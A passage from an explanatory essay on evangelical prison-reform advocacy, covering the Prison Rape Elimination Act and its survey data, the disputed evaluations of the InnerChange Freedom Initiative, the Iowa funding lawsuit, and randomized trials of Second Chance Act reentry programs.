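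The clearest concession was to prison officials. The American Correctional Association, which represents the profession, endorsed the bill in April 2003. Its chief lobbyist, Joe Weedon, told Christianity Today that earlier bills had not given states the money to meet their requirements, and that this "was really the sticking point." With the association's support, the bill no longer faced the opponents most likely to persuade Congress that it would make prisons unmanageable. Including a right to sue might well have lost that support.

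The unanimous vote is thus weak evidence that conservatives had changed their minds about punishment. Members of Congress could condemn rape and approve some spending at almost no political risk. The evangelical groups gave stronger evidence of commitment over the next nine years, when news coverage had moved on and the law still had no standards.

### How the Act works

The Act relies first on information. It requires the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), the Justice Department's statistical agency, to measure sexual abuse in custody and identify the facilities where it is most and least common. Legislators, reporters and wardens can then see which prisons are failing. BJS has collected officials' records every year since 2004 and has surveyed inmates in four rounds since 2007.

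The Act also set up a commission to study the problem and recommend standards for the attorney general to adopt. The commission held nine public hearings between 2005 and 2007 and reported in 2009. Attorney General Eric Holder missed the 2010 deadline for acting on its recommendations.

Evangelical groups kept pressing Holder. The National Association of Evangelicals wrote to him in May 2010 that "those behind bars deserve the same protections against violence as those on the outside," Religion News Service reported. Justice Fellowship announced a letter from groups on the left and right demanding that he stop delaying, according to Religion & Liberty Online's *Political Activism on Prison Rape*. When the department published draft standards in 2011, Prison Fellowship and the National Association of Evangelicals joined critics including the ACLU and the Church of Scientology. The critics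 objected that the draft did not require any enforcement mechanism, according to Christianity Today's *Group Criticizes Attorney General's Proposed Prison Rape Standards* (2011).

The final rule, the Department of Justice's *National Standards to Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Prison Rape* (2012), took effect on August 20, 2012. The department had drafted separate standards for adult prisons and jails, juvenile facilities, police lockups and community facilities such as halfway houses. The standards bar male guards from routinely patting down female inmates. The National Association of Evangelicals welcomed the standards and said they should have come sooner.

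Auditors check whether facilities comply, and they audit federal prisons every three years. States that do not comply can lose 5 percent of the Justice Department funding they would have used for prisons. The Act let governors avoid the cut by promising to spend that 5 percent on reaching compliance.

Jenness and Smyth concluded in 2011 that the Act was symbolic, because it expressed disapproval of prison rape but did not make prisons do much about it. They argued that the corrections profession had largely set the terms of its own regulation. Part of this argument is out of date, since the government later adopted standards in the final rule. But the penalty is modest and prisoners have no right to sue under the Act, much as Jenness and Smyth described, and both facts leave enforcement to officials.

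### What the surveys have found

BJS asks inmates about specific sexual activities in the previous 12 months, or since they arrived if that was more recent. It then asks whether another inmate or a staff member forced or pressured them. Any sexual activity with staff counts as abuse, even if the inmate describes it as willing, because inmates cannot legally consent to it. The survey covers unwanted sexual touching as well as rape, but not sexual harassment.

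Field, Lauger and Kottke-Weaver's *Sexual Victimization in Prisons Reported by Inmates, 2023–24* (2025) gives the results for all four rounds in state and federal prisons. Their *Sexual Victimization in Local Jails Reported by Inmates, 2023–24* (2025) gives the results for jails, which are locally run and mostly hold people awaiting trial or serving short sentences.

| Inmates reporting abuse | 2007 | 2008–09 | 2011–12 | 2023–24 |
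|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisons: any abuse | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Prisons: by another inmate | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Prisons: by staff | 2.9% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Jails: any abuse | 3.2% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Jails: by another inmate | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Jails: by staff | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The figures for abuse by another inmate and abuse by staff can add up to more than the total because some inmates reported both.

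These results are disappointing for a law meant to eliminate prison rape. The overall rate in prisons has shown no statistically significant change since 2007, and the rate in jails has risen. BJS estimates that in 2023–24 about 49,300 prison inmates and 24,100 jail inmates had been abused within the past year. Rates at some facilities were far above average. At Bedford Hills, a women's prison in New York, 18.6 percent of inmates reported abuse, although the small sample makes that figure uncertain.

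The most encouraging result is that reported abuse by prison staff fell from 2.9 percent to 2.2 percent. But most of that drop had occurred by 2011–12, before the standards took effect, and the change since then is too small to distinguish from chance. The earlier surveys and hearings might have made officials more careful, but the figures cannot show this because there is no comparable group of American prisons that the Act did not cover.

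The surveys also can't show what happened right after 2003, since the first round came four years later. Supporters of the bill had cited much higher numbers. The Act used an estimate of 13 percent, and a study of seven Midwestern prisons found that 21 percent of inmates had experienced pressured or forced sex. Estimates in older studies ranged from zero to 40 percent. The researchers used different definitions and periods, and the Midwestern study asked whether an inmate had ever had such an experience there. The difference between 13 or 21 percent and 4 percent therefore shouldn't be credited to the Act.

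The surveys have other limits. They are anonymous, so nobody can investigate the answers. Some victims will not disclose abuse even anonymously, and some reports may be false. Field and colleagues say they do not know which error is larger. Only about 56 percent of the prison inmates and 45 percent of the jail inmates selected in 2023–24 completed an interview. Some of the increase in jails could be because people have become more willing to disclose abuse.

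### Why allegations can rise while abuse falls

Allegations of sexual victimization recorded by prison officials rose 121 percent between 2013 and 2016, according to Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) figures quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Sexual Victimization Allegations Reported by Administrators in Adult Correctional Facilities*. BJS attributed the rise partly to officials' response to the 2012 standards. In 2020 administrators recorded 36,264 allegations, of which investigators substantiated 2,351.

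Better reporting can produce such an increase by itself. Suppose a prison has 100 assaults in a year and victims report only 5 because they fear retaliation. The prison then sets up a confidential telephone line and starts recording every complaint. The next year it has 60 assaults and victims report 30. Abuse has fallen by 40 percent, but the number of allegations is six times as high. A warden who wants low numbers could also reduce allegations by discouraging complaints.

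For this reason, the inmate surveys are a better guide to the amount of abuse. They found no significant increase in prisons between 2011–12 and 2023–24, which suggests that much of the jump in prison officials' records came from changes in reporting. The records still show how institutions respond to allegations. A low substantiation rate does not mean the unsubstantiated allegations were false, since investigators may be unable to prove an assault that nobody else saw.

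### Audits and weak enforcement

Nolan readily admitted to The Marshall Project in 2015 that the law had not come close to eliminating prison rape. He could still claim that it had made Justice Fellowship a force on issues beyond religion. The campaign was a political success for the reformers, but the evidence that the law benefited prisoners is much weaker.

The system failed badly at a federal women's prison in Dublin, California, where prosecutors charged the warden, the chaplain and nine other officers with sexually abusing inmates. Officials promised reform in 2021, but ProPublica's *A Federal Women's Prison Became a "Rape Club"* (2026) found more than 185 cases over five years in which women in prison had accused officers of sexual abuse. More than a dozen current and former federal prison employees told ProPublica they had seen few or no meaningful improvements.

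Audits should have caught such problems. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, counted about 8,500 allegations of sexual abuse in federal prisons from 2014 through 2022. GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026) identifies weaknesses that could make the audits, which take place every three years, less effective. GAO also found that some prisons had passed during widespread abuse, so a pass is poor evidence that a prison is safe.

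Conservatives have criticized the enforcement too. In its *Statement for the Record* to the Senate, the conservative criminal justice campaign Right on Crime cites a bipartisan congressional finding that staff had abused women in at least two-thirds of the federal prisons that hold them. It adds that prosecutors too rarely use an existing law against sexual acts between federal officers and people in their custody. Prosecution would target the abusers directly, unlike a cut in a state's grant, which may never affect them.

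### What the Justice Department changed in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration cut off funding for the PREA Resource Center, which trains prison systems and auditors to apply the standards. Alexander and Hyman (2025) protested the cut in May 2025 in *The prison rape loophole in 'Tough on Crime' politics*. In December, the Justice Department sent auditors a memo telling them to stop checking the provisions that protect transgender, intersex and gender-nonconforming prisoners, according to Diaz (2025) in *DOJ orders prison inspectors to stop considering LGBTQ safety standards*. The department said it was revising the rules to fit an executive order that recognizes only two sexes. Prison Legal News reported that facilities would no longer face penalties for violating those provisions.

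The 2012 rules require prisons to decide case by case where to house a transgender prisoner, and to consider the prisoner's own view of what is safe. They also require access to separate showers and forbid searches done only to determine a prisoner's anatomy. Other standards, including those on abuse by staff, still apply. But Heck's *When Enforcement Pauses* argues that the Act's dependence on the Justice Department is a general weakness, since a change of policy there can suspend a protection without a vote in Congress.

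In May 2026, a transgender woman in a men's prison sued under the name Paulina Poe. Her lawyers argue that the department cannot set aside binding rules with a memo. The *Poe v. DOJ Complaint* (2026) describes the 2003 Act's message as "rape should never be part of someone's punishment." Colson said almost exactly this when he lobbied for the Act, and his principle made no exception for any group of prisoners.

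New BJS figures suggest that the prisoners affected are among those in most danger. In October 2026, the bureau published survey results that classified inmates as men, women or "other," a category that includes transgender people. According to The Advocate's *Trump Justice Department obscures trans victims of prison sexual abuse* (2026), about 32 percent of the "other" group in prisons and 26 percent in jails reported abuse, compared with 4.1 percent of all prison inmates.

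On December 3, 2026, the department formally proposed to remove gender identity from the standards. *Open Season* (Douglas, 2026) reports that the proposal would require facilities to house prisoners according to the federal government's definition of biological sex. The 2012 provisions formally remain in effect until the department adopts a final rule, but its auditors have orders not to check them.

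## The InnerChange prison program and the dispute over its results

In 1997 Prison Fellowship opened its most ambitious program, the InnerChange Freedom Initiative, a Christian unit inside a Texas prison. It claimed that the men who lived there would be less likely to return to crime. Researchers could test that claim, and might find it false, by measuring recidivism as rearrest, reconviction or return to prison. Prison Fellowship's case against prison rape did not require it to claim that prisoners would change, and its claim that they have God-given dignity could not be tested in this way.

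### A Christian unit in a Texas prison

InnerChange was modeled on a prison in Brazil where Mario Ottoboni, a Catholic community leader, had started a volunteer ministry in 1973, according to Liberty's *The Story of Inner Change Freedom Initiative*. Johnson (2012) writes in the magazine Corrections Today that Colson tried to interest several American governors before George W. Bush of Texas agreed. The program began in April 1997 at a 378-bed prison near Houston, now called the Carol Vance Unit, which set aside 200 beds for it. Prison Fellowship paid for the program's staff and materials, and the state paid for guards, food and medical care.

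*InnerChange Freedom Initiative*, the evaluation by Johnson and Larson (2003), gives the fullest description of the unit. To enter, a prisoner had to volunteer, speak English and have roughly 16 to 24 months left to serve. He also had to be returning to the Houston area, where the program's volunteers lived. The program excluded sex offenders. It was meant for men whose conduct had earned them permission to work outside the prison with little supervision, but officials relaxed this rule when too few men qualified.

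Participants did not have to be Christians. Jack Cowley, the program's national director of operations, told Christianity Today in 2001, "We've got Muslims," but added that anyone who stayed had "to act like a Christian."

The first phase lasted 12 months and combined Bible classes with a prison job, schooling and life-skills training. Many men got up at 4:30 a.m. to study or pray, and lights went out at 10 p.m. Their living areas had no television. Evening sessions covered faith on Monday, mentoring on Tuesday, substance abuse on Wednesday, family and crime victims on Thursday, and Bible study on Friday. One man complained to Johnson and Larson that it was "Bible study on top of Bible study." Another said he had never seen prisoners in other institutions help each other and pray for each other's families.

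After six months, each man was supposed to get a mentor, a Christian volunteer from Houston who would visit him for at least two hours a week. In the second phase, which lasted 6 to 12 months, participants could leave the prison during the day for community service, such as building houses with Habitat for Humanity.

The third phase began at release and lasted another 6 to 12 months. Ideally, the mentor would help with work and transportation and go with the man to see his parole officer, but a significant number of men never had a mentor because the state paroled them too early. Two employees kept track of well over 300 former prisoners and guaranteed help only to those who had completed at least 16 months in the unit. Johnson and Larson note that the men who went without this help may have needed it most.

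### How the Bush administration used the program

Soon after becoming president in 2001, Bush set up a White House office to promote government support for religious charities. At an early meeting, someone asked how he knew their programs would work. "Chuck Colson over here can tell you it works," he replied, referring to InnerChange, according to Christianity Today's 2001 profile. A newspaper article summarized by The Pluralism Project reported that Bush saw the program as a model for the rest of the country.

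Colson was telling supporters at the time that 80 men had finished the program and only three were back in custody. Sam Dye, who directed the InnerChange unit in Iowa, worried that such claims would raise expectations "way too high." He said a 30 percent recidivism rate at his own unit would be a revolution.

Johnson and Larson's published results seemed to prove Colson right. Mark Kleiman, a UCLA professor who studied crime, described the reaction in Slate's *Faith-Based Fudging* (2003). Colson celebrated with Bush at the White House. Tom DeLay, the House majority leader, issued a triumphant press release, and the Wall Street Journal accused the program's critics of "turning a blind eye to science." The results also helped Bush's plan to bring InnerChange into federal prisons.

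### What the Texas evaluation found

Prison Fellowship commissioned the evaluation, but the recidivism figures came from the Criminal Justice Policy Council, a state agency. Johnson and Larson studied 177 men who had entered the program between April 1997 and January 1999 and left prison before September 2000. They compared these men with 1,754 released prisoners who met the entry rules but had not taken part. The two groups were similar in race, age, type of offense and a standard score for the risk of reoffending.

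Johnson and Larson then looked at who was arrested or returned to prison within two years. A man could return to prison for a new crime or for violating parole. Only 75 of the 177 participants had graduated, so the results for graduates were very different from the results for all participants.

| Within two years of release | Number of men | Arrested | Returned to prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 75 | 17.3% | 8.0% |
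| Participants who did not graduate | 102 | 50.0% | 36.3% |
| All participants | 177 | 36.2% | 24.3% |
| Matched comparison group | 1,754 | 35.0% | 20.3% |

The program's supporters compared the 8 percent of graduates who returned to prison with the 20.3 percent of the comparison group. Johnson and Larson put those figures near the top of their summary, but they also reported that participants as a whole did slightly worse than the comparison group, with differences small enough to be due to chance. They wrote that taking part was "not related to recidivism reduction."

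### Why the graduates looked so successful

The graduates' results suffer from selection bias, an error that arises when the people who finish a program already differ from those they are compared with. The program's good and bad results both come from splitting its 177 participants by whether they graduated. Six of the 75 graduates (8 percent) went back to prison, compared with 37 of the 102 men who did not graduate (about 36 percent). Of all 177 participants, 43 (about 24 percent) went back.

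The rules for graduating almost guaranteed this. A man normally had to complete 16 months in the unit and at least six months of the program after release. He also had to have held a job and been active in a church for the previous three months. Someone who returned to prison eight weeks after his release therefore counted as a non-graduate, but men who returned that quickly were not removed from the comparison group.

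Even if the program had had no effect, some of the 177 men would still have found work, kept it and gone to church, and these men would have been less likely than the others to return to prison. If we called them graduates and compared them with ordinary released prisoners, the program would look very successful despite having done nothing.

Kleiman called this "counting the winners and ignoring the losers." Anne Piehl, a Harvard professor who had reviewed the study before publication, told him it was "cooking the books." Kleiman argued that only the results for all 177 men had any value. Medical researchers use the same approach in an intent-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient assigned to a drug, including those who stop taking it, because patients who stop may differ from those who continue.

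The comparison group's figures strongly support his argument. If the participants had returned to prison at that group's rate of 20.3 percent, about 15 of the graduates and 21 of the other men would have gone back. The actual numbers were 6 and 37. If we credit the program with keeping nine graduates out of prison, we must also blame it for sending back 16 of the other men. It is much more plausible that the graduates were less likely to return to prison from the start.

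Kleiman went a little too far when he put the program's effect at "zero or a little worse than zero." The four-point difference in returns to prison could easily be chance, so the study is not good evidence that InnerChange did harm. With only 177 participants, a small benefit could also have gone undetected. But the White House had no reason, based on this study, to say the program worked.

### How Johnson and Larson defended their results

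Johnson and Larson had anticipated much of this criticism. They had planned to choose participants at random from the eligible applicants, which would have made the comparison far more reliable, but so few men qualified that the program took nearly all of them. The researchers admitted they could not rule out selection bias, though they doubted the program had attracted the best prisoners. Many prison staff thought applicants were trying to con their way to early parole.

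Another comparison group was 560 men who had volunteered but could not enter the program, for example because their sentences were too long or they were not returning to Houston. This group is a useful check on whether volunteers are unusually motivated. Of these men, 19.1 percent returned to prison, compared with 24.3 percent of participants, so the comparison does not help the program's case.

Johnson and Larson agreed that the definition of a graduate was too strict and favored the program, so they repeated the analysis without the first six months after release. In that analysis, 8 percent of graduates returned to prison, compared with 34 percent of non-graduates. This doesn't solve the problem, because the men who had shown they could hold a job were still counted as graduates and most of those who had not were counted as non-graduates.

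Johnson and Larson's most interesting comparison was between the graduates and 51 participants whom the state had paroled before they could finish. They thought these men, who had not quit or been expelled, might be the fairest comparison group. Yet 47 percent of the early parolees returned to prison, and they did much worse than the 1,754 matched prisoners who had received none of the program. If missing part of the program were the only reason, they should have done at least as well as men who had missed all of it. The graduates had also been required to prove themselves after release, and the early parolees had not.

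A better defense was that the evaluation covered the first men to go through a new program, before its staff had solved the early problems. John DiIulio, the first director of Bush's faith-based office and the founder of the research center behind the study, conceded to Slate that the results were not what supporters had hoped for, but added that a single study rarely settles whether an idea works. Jerry Wilger, the InnerChange program manager, thought it unfair to count dropouts against the program. Colson called Kleiman's article an attack on Bush and his faith-based policy.

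Johnson canceled an interview with Slate. When he returned to the results in 2012, he gave the figures for all participants first and described the evidence as preliminary. He still emphasized that completing the program was "associated with lower rates of recidivism," which is true but does not show that the program caused them.

The same argument arose over other faith-based prison programs. According to a column in Townhall, the critic Alexander Volokh insisted that a program must count everyone who enters, even a man who leaves after an hour. In WORLD's *More on faith-based prison programs*, the columnist replied that this makes it impossible to measure how a program helps the inmates who sincerely take part. He has a point, since nobody expects a class to help a man who does not attend. But to measure that benefit, researchers would need to compare sincere participants with equally sincere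 prisoners who never had the chance to join.

### The Minnesota study

The best evidence for InnerChange comes from Minnesota, where it opened at the Lino Lakes prison in 2002. In 2013, Duwe and King published a study of 732 men released from the state's prisons. Half the men had entered the program and half had not, and the researchers followed them for a little over three years on average. The Minnesota Department of Corrections describes the study in *An Outcome Evaluation of the InnerChange Freedom Initiative in Minnesota* (2012).

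Starting in 2004, Prison Fellowship added more teaching to the program on problems known to lead to crime, such as addiction and habits of thought that excuse breaking the law. The department's researchers believed that this change, along with the staff's greater experience, might explain why their results were better than those in Texas. The share of men who completed all three phases was no higher than in Texas, at 39 percent compared with 42 percent.

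The researchers used propensity score matching to find a fair comparison group. They estimated how likely each prisoner was to join InnerChange from 27 facts about him, including his age, offense, past convictions, religion and disciplinary record. They then matched each of the 366 participants with a nonparticipant who had been about as likely to join. Any two matched men could still differ, but the groups were similar on average.

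The researchers counted all 366 participants, including the 154 who dropped out before leaving prison, so Kleiman's main objection to the Texas results does not apply.

| Outcome | Participants | Matched group | Estimated reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest | 42.1% | 51.1% | 26% |
| Reconviction | 25.4% | 34.2% | 35% |
| Return to prison for a new crime | 8.7% | 13.1% | 40% |
| Return to prison for breaking release conditions | 33.1% | 36.3% | Not statistically significant |

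The last column comes from a statistical model that accounts for when each man reoffended and for remaining differences between the groups. A 40 percent reduction corresponds to only about 32 men returning to prison for new crimes instead of 48, but that would still be worthwhile for a program whose costs fall mostly on donors and volunteers. *Faith-based re-entry program for prisoners saves money, reduces recidivism, study finds* (2013) reports on a cost-benefit analysis, co-written by Johnson, that put the Minnesota program's savings at $3 million. This estimate depends on the program having caused the fall in reoffending.

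Matching can remove only the differences that researchers measure. Before matching, 59.2 percent of nonparticipants had been rearrested, 17 points more than participants. Matching reduced the gap to 9 points, so nearly half of the original gap came from measured differences between the men who joined and those who did not. The 27 facts used for matching did not include determination to change. A man who volunteers for 18 months of classes may well be more determined than another man with the same age, offense and record. If so, the program's true effect is smaller than the table suggests. The department's researchers acknowledged that they could not rule this out.

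They had the same difficulty with mentors. Of the 131 participants who met a mentor both in prison and after release, only about one returned to prison for a new crime, compared with 14.5 percent of those who had no mentor. But the men who kept seeing their mentors may have been the most motivated. Johnson and Larson's interviews in Texas also suggest that getting into trouble can lead men to avoid their mentors. One man moved out of his parents' house without giving his mentor the new telephone number, and within a few months he was using drugs.

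Even if the program reduced crime, it's hard to say whether religious conversion was the reason. Participants also received job preparation, addiction classes and help from people outside prison. Overall, non-Christians benefited about as much as Christians, which suggests that the practical help mattered. Religion might still have been essential, because churches supplied most of the volunteers.

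Research on other religious programs has had mixed results. The department's review of earlier work describes two studies of Prison Fellowship's activities in four New York prisons, neither of which found a significant effect on participants as a whole, though the men who attended the most Bible studies did better. An evaluation of Ridge House, a residential program in Nevada, found no effect on rearrest except for minor offenses such as gambling and disorderly conduct. Some other studies linked frequent religious activity in prison with fewer rearrests, but prisoners who choose to attend frequently may already be less likely to reoffend.

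The Minnesota results make it plausible that a well-run Christian program can modestly reduce reoffending, and they are much better evidence than the Texas graduates' figures. However, neither evaluation of InnerChange assigned prisoners at random, so neither can show with confidence how much of the difference the program caused.

### The lawsuit in Iowa

InnerChange had also opened at a prison in Newton, Iowa, in 1999. The state provided part of its funding there from money earned on prisoners' telephone calls. Dye told Christianity Today that this money paid for nonreligious services and did not come from taxes appropriated by the legislature.

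In February 2003 the advocacy group Americans United for Separation of Church and State challenged the program in federal court, along with inmates, their relatives and taxpayers. They argued that it unconstitutionally indoctrinated participants. Mark Earley, Prison Fellowship's president, replied that the program was legal because nobody had to join. John Whitehead of the Rutherford Institute told Christianity Today (2003) that a Supreme Court ruling against the program would "stop Bush's faith-based initiative dead in its tracks."

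In June 2006, federal district judge Robert Pratt ordered the Iowa program to close and repay the state more than $1.5 million. He found the program "pervasively sectarian," according to Becket's *Americans United for Separation of Church and State v. Prison Fellowship Ministries*. Becket, the law firm that handled Prison Fellowship's appeal, argued that other federal courts had rejected the doctrine behind that phrase.

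In December 2007, the appeals court agreed that Iowa's direct payments had violated the First Amendment's Establishment Clause, which forbids the government to establish a religion. Benton (2007) wrote the opinion in *Americans United v. Prison Fellowship*, and the retired Supreme Court justice Sandra Day O'Connor sat on the three-judge panel.

Under the clause, public money can reach a religious group when the people who receive state aid choose to spend it there, as when parents use a voucher at a religious school. Iowa had tried to make its funding look more like this by paying InnerChange a daily amount instead of reimbursing its costs. But for the prisoners "it was InnerChange or nothing," as Prison Legal News' *Eighth Circuit Holds State Funding of Iowa Faith-Based Prison Unconstitutional* put it, because they had no comparable secular program to choose.

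This also answered Earley's point about consent. A prisoner could refuse to join, but he could not take the state's money to another program. Colson had warned against letting the government pick among religions in prison when he campaigned for prisoners' right to worship, but in Iowa the state was paying for his religion.

The court reversed the order that Prison Fellowship repay the $1.5 million it had received for services before the 2006 ruling. It found that the legislature had not acted in bad faith, and Prison Fellowship had received the money under laws it could presume were valid. Earley (2007), in *Prison Fellowship responds to 8th Circuit rehab program ruling*, stressed that the order to close the program did not apply to programs without state funding. Prison Fellowship could therefore continue to run InnerChange where donors paid for it, as in Minnesota.

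Whether or not the program reduced crime, the state could not directly fund religious instruction, but private donors could pay for it.

InnerChange once had eight programs in five states, three of them for women. It closed in 2016, but people still misquote the Texas results. Open Access Government's *Offender led religious movements* (2024) reports that 8 percent of participants were arrested within two years, compared with 20 percent of similar prisoners. Those figures are for returns to prison, and the 8 percent covers only graduates. The arrest rates were 36 percent for all participants and 35 percent for the comparison group.

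## From help after release to shorter sentences, 2008 to 2018

While the courts were deciding whether Iowa could pay for InnerChange, Prison Fellowship was asking Congress to fund reentry, a released prisoner's return to work, housing and family. Secular agencies and churches would both be able to compete for the money. Congress agreed in 2008. Over the next ten years, Prison Fellowship and its allies also asked for shorter sentences. This was harder to ask of conservatives, because a voter can want a burglar to find a job after release and still think he should serve his full term.

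### Bush and the Second Chance Act

President Bush raised prisoner reentry in his January 2004 State of the Union address. He said that about 600,000 prisoners would be released that year, and that those who could not find work, a home or help were much more likely to return to crime. He proposed $300 million over four years for job training, transitional housing and mentoring, "including from faith-based groups," according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (2004). "America is the land of second chance," he said, a phrase that could appeal to evangelicals as a reference to redemption and to nonreligious listeners as a familiar American idea.

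Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Danny Davis, an Illinois Democrat, sponsored the first version of the Second Chance Act that June. The White House's *Statement on the Second Chance Act 2004* (2004) repeated Bush's argument almost word for word, but the bill took four years to pass. In March 2007, the House Subcommittee on Crime, Terrorism, and Homeland Security heard from Jack Cowley, who had run InnerChange's operations and now directed the prison work of Alpha, a Christian program. The other witnesses included a county corrections official and the head of Goodwill Industries in Houston.

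The bill's supporters were an unusually mixed group. The Episcopal Church's *Support the Second Chance Act to invest in prisoner re-entry programs* (2007) describes an alert asking more than 21,000 Episcopalians to contact their senators. An invitation to a party at the Capitol, *Reception to Celebrate the President's Signature of the Second Chance Act* (2008), lists sponsors including Prison Fellowship, Catholic Charities, a United Methodist agency, the National Sheriffs' Association and the liberal Open Society Policy Center.

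WORLD's *Sentence served* reports that Pat Nolan had worked on the bill from the start and that he credited this whole coalition. The Marshall Project likewise reports only that Justice Fellowship's members helped pass the law. There is also some evidence that the ministry had changed the minds of individual conservatives. Reason's *Jailhouse Converts?* summarizes a New York Times Magazine article that described Sam Brownback and Rick Santorum, two senators popular with the religious right, as moved by the success of Colson's prison work. They were beginning to see harm in mandatory minimum sentences and the abolition of parole. Brownback was one of the three senators who watched Bush sign the Act.

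The House had passed the bill in November 2007 by 347 votes to 62, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent the following March, according to the Social Security Administration's *President Signs Public Law 110-199* (2008). The 62 votes against the bill show that helping former prisoners was more controversial than condemning prison rape, which Congress had done without opposition.

At the signing on April 9, 2008, Bush said that "the work of redemption reflects our values; it also reflects our national interests." He meant that when former prisoners return to crime, taxpayers lose money, employers lose workers and children lose their parents. But most of his speech was about mercy. He praised volunteers in churches, synagogues, temples and mosques, and said that he had stopped drinking with the help of a "more powerful force" than a government program.

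The Act authorizes grants to state, local and tribal governments and to nonprofit groups for job placement, housing, drug treatment, medical care, family counseling and mentoring. It also directs federal prisons to help inmates get identification, such as a Social Security card, before they leave. WORLD put the cost at $362 million over two years. A church group could receive a grant to mentor former prisoners but could not spend it on religious instruction, for much the same reason that Iowa could not pay for InnerChange.

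Bush also claimed the idea already worked. In *Remarks on Signing the Second Chance Act of 2007* (2008), he said that more than 12,800 people had enrolled in his administration's pilot programs and that only 18 percent had been arrested again within a year, less than half the national average. This figure could reflect the same selection bias as the InnerChange graduates' results, so the programs still needed a fair test.

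### What the evaluations found

The Justice Department paid for such a test. *Evaluation of Seven Second Chance Act Adult Demonstration Programs* (D'Amico and Kim, 2018) studied 966 people in seven places, from San Francisco to Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. All had a medium or high risk of reoffending and had agreed to join. Between December 2011 and March 2013, a computer randomly assigned 606 to the program and 360 to a control group, which could use any other help available. Johnson and Larson had wanted to use random assignment in Texas but could not find enough eligible men.

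Random assignment addresses the problem of motivation, because determined people are about equally likely to be placed in either group. D'Amico and Kim also counted everyone assigned to the program, as Mark Kleiman had wanted for InnerChange.

After 30 months, the program's participants were as likely as the control group to have been rearrested, reconvicted, or returned to prison or jail. They had slightly more arrests and convictions on average, perhaps because their case managers were watching them more closely. But about two years after enrolling, they were earning over 70 percent more than the control group, although many people in both groups had no job.

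That result gave supporters reason to hope, since people with steady jobs tend to commit fewer crimes. If the program had put people on a better path, its effect on crime might have taken longer to appear. *SCA Follow-Up Study* (Markovitz, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) therefore tracked the same people for nearly ten years. The two groups' records were so similar that the same approximate figures describe both.

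| Share of participants with at least one | After 30 months | After nearly 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 60% | 75% |
| New conviction | 45% | 75% |
| Return to prison or jail | 60% | 70% |

The advantage in earnings had disappeared too. Between July 2022 and June 2024, about 45 percent of each group worked at some point, and in a couple of quarters the control group earned significantly more. The pandemic came between the two sets of measurements but seems to have affected both groups alike.

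Markovitz and colleagues found one encouraging result. Among people who enrolled at 30 or older, the program group had fewer arrests and convictions than the control group and spent about 90 fewer days locked up. The difference might be real, since older people may be more ready to use help. But when researchers split a sample in several ways, one split can show a difference by chance, and D'Amico and Kim had seen no consistent pattern by age at 30 months. Markovitz and colleagues call the finding exploratory and want others to try to repeat it.

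A second evaluation covered seven projects that received grants in 2011. *Cross-Site Evaluation of the Bureau of Justice Assistance FY 2011 Second Chance Act* (Lindquist, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) put the average cost at $6,778 per participant. Participants received more services and did better in employment and in finding independent housing, but not on rearrest.

These results are disappointing, but they do not show that help after release is useless. In the first study, the control group often found similar help elsewhere, and the program spent only about $2,800 more on each participant. More than half of both groups still wanted more help with housing, health care and finding work. The seven grantees were also all public agencies, such as state corrections departments and a sheriff's office, so the trial provides little evidence about the church volunteers Bush had praised. D'Amico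 and Kim warn against applying their results to the whole Act.

Some religious supporters still make much larger claims for the Act. The National Association of Evangelicals, urging Congress to fund it for 2027, says that national recidivism rates have fallen by 23 percent since it passed. But policing, sentencing and many other things also changed in those years. If the grants had caused much of the fall, we would expect the randomized trial to show some reduction, and it found none.

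Bush had said that "everybody matters," which is a reason to help a former prisoner find housing even if it does not make him less likely to reoffend. But he and Nolan also told the public that reentry programs would reduce crime. Nolan pointed out that more than half of released prisoners were back within three years, according to The Christian Post's *Bush Gives Prisoners Second Chance to Better Life*. A campaign that makes both arguments will find it hard to rely on the moral one alone if the programs fail to reduce crime.

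### Crack sentences and the Colson Task Force

Nolan had been concerned about sentencing since he telephoned Republicans from prison about crack cocaine. Under the 1986 law, a dealer needed to sell 100 times as much powder cocaine as crack to face the same mandatory sentence. The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 cut that ratio to 18 to 1. Nolan had wanted the two drugs treated equally, so this was only a partial victory. The Marshall Project again says that Justice Fellowship's members helped. Prison Fellowship's *Justice Reform* lists the law among the organization's "greatest federal victories."

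The 2010 law did not help people already serving sentences under the old ratio, and it left most other mandatory sentences unchanged. For several years Congress could not agree on what to do about those, but it did set up a task force on federal prisons, named after Colson, who had died in 2012. Craig DeRoche, who led Prison Fellowship's advocacy, served on it in 2015. His story was similar to Colson's and Nolan's. He was a former state politician who had struggled after several alcohol-related arrests and had come to see criminal justice through his faith.

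The appointment shows how respectable the ministry had become in Washington. Congress would probably not have named a study of federal prisons after Colson if his views had still seemed eccentric. But the seat on the task force only let the ministry present its views. It had no vote in Congress, where the sentencing bills were going badly.

Prison Fellowship and other religious groups endorsed the Smarter Sentencing Act in 2015, but it stalled. Later that year DeRoche testified for the Sentencing Reform and Corrections Act, a compromise sponsored by Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee. The committee approved the bill that year and again in the next Congress, but it never reached the Senate floor.

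### Reaching the churches

Prison Fellowship also had difficulty because most churches were not interested in changing the law. Christianity Today's *Adding Criminal Justice Reform to Prison Ministry* reported a 2016 survey in which 80 percent of churches said they did no advocacy on criminal justice. Black pastors were far more likely to be involved (42 percent) than white pastors (16 percent). The white evangelical churches whose members had the most influence with Republican politicians were therefore doing the least.

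Prison Fellowship had mostly appealed to these churches through charity. Its Angel Tree program, for example, asks people to buy Christmas presents for prisoners' children, which they can do without forming an opinion on mandatory sentences. In 2016 the ministry appointed someone to organize volunteers for advocacy and recruited 18 politicians from both parties to a Faith and Justice Fellowship. Members promised to work to restore communities, victims and offenders, but they did not have to support any particular bill.

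The same year, the Southern Baptist Convention's policy arm, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, put criminal justice on its legislative agenda for the first time. Its president, Russell Moore, said he was "consistently hearing from pastors about racial disparities" in the system and about the strain it put on families. Colson had found it hard to talk about race, so Moore's willingness to do so was a real change for a prominent white evangelical leader.

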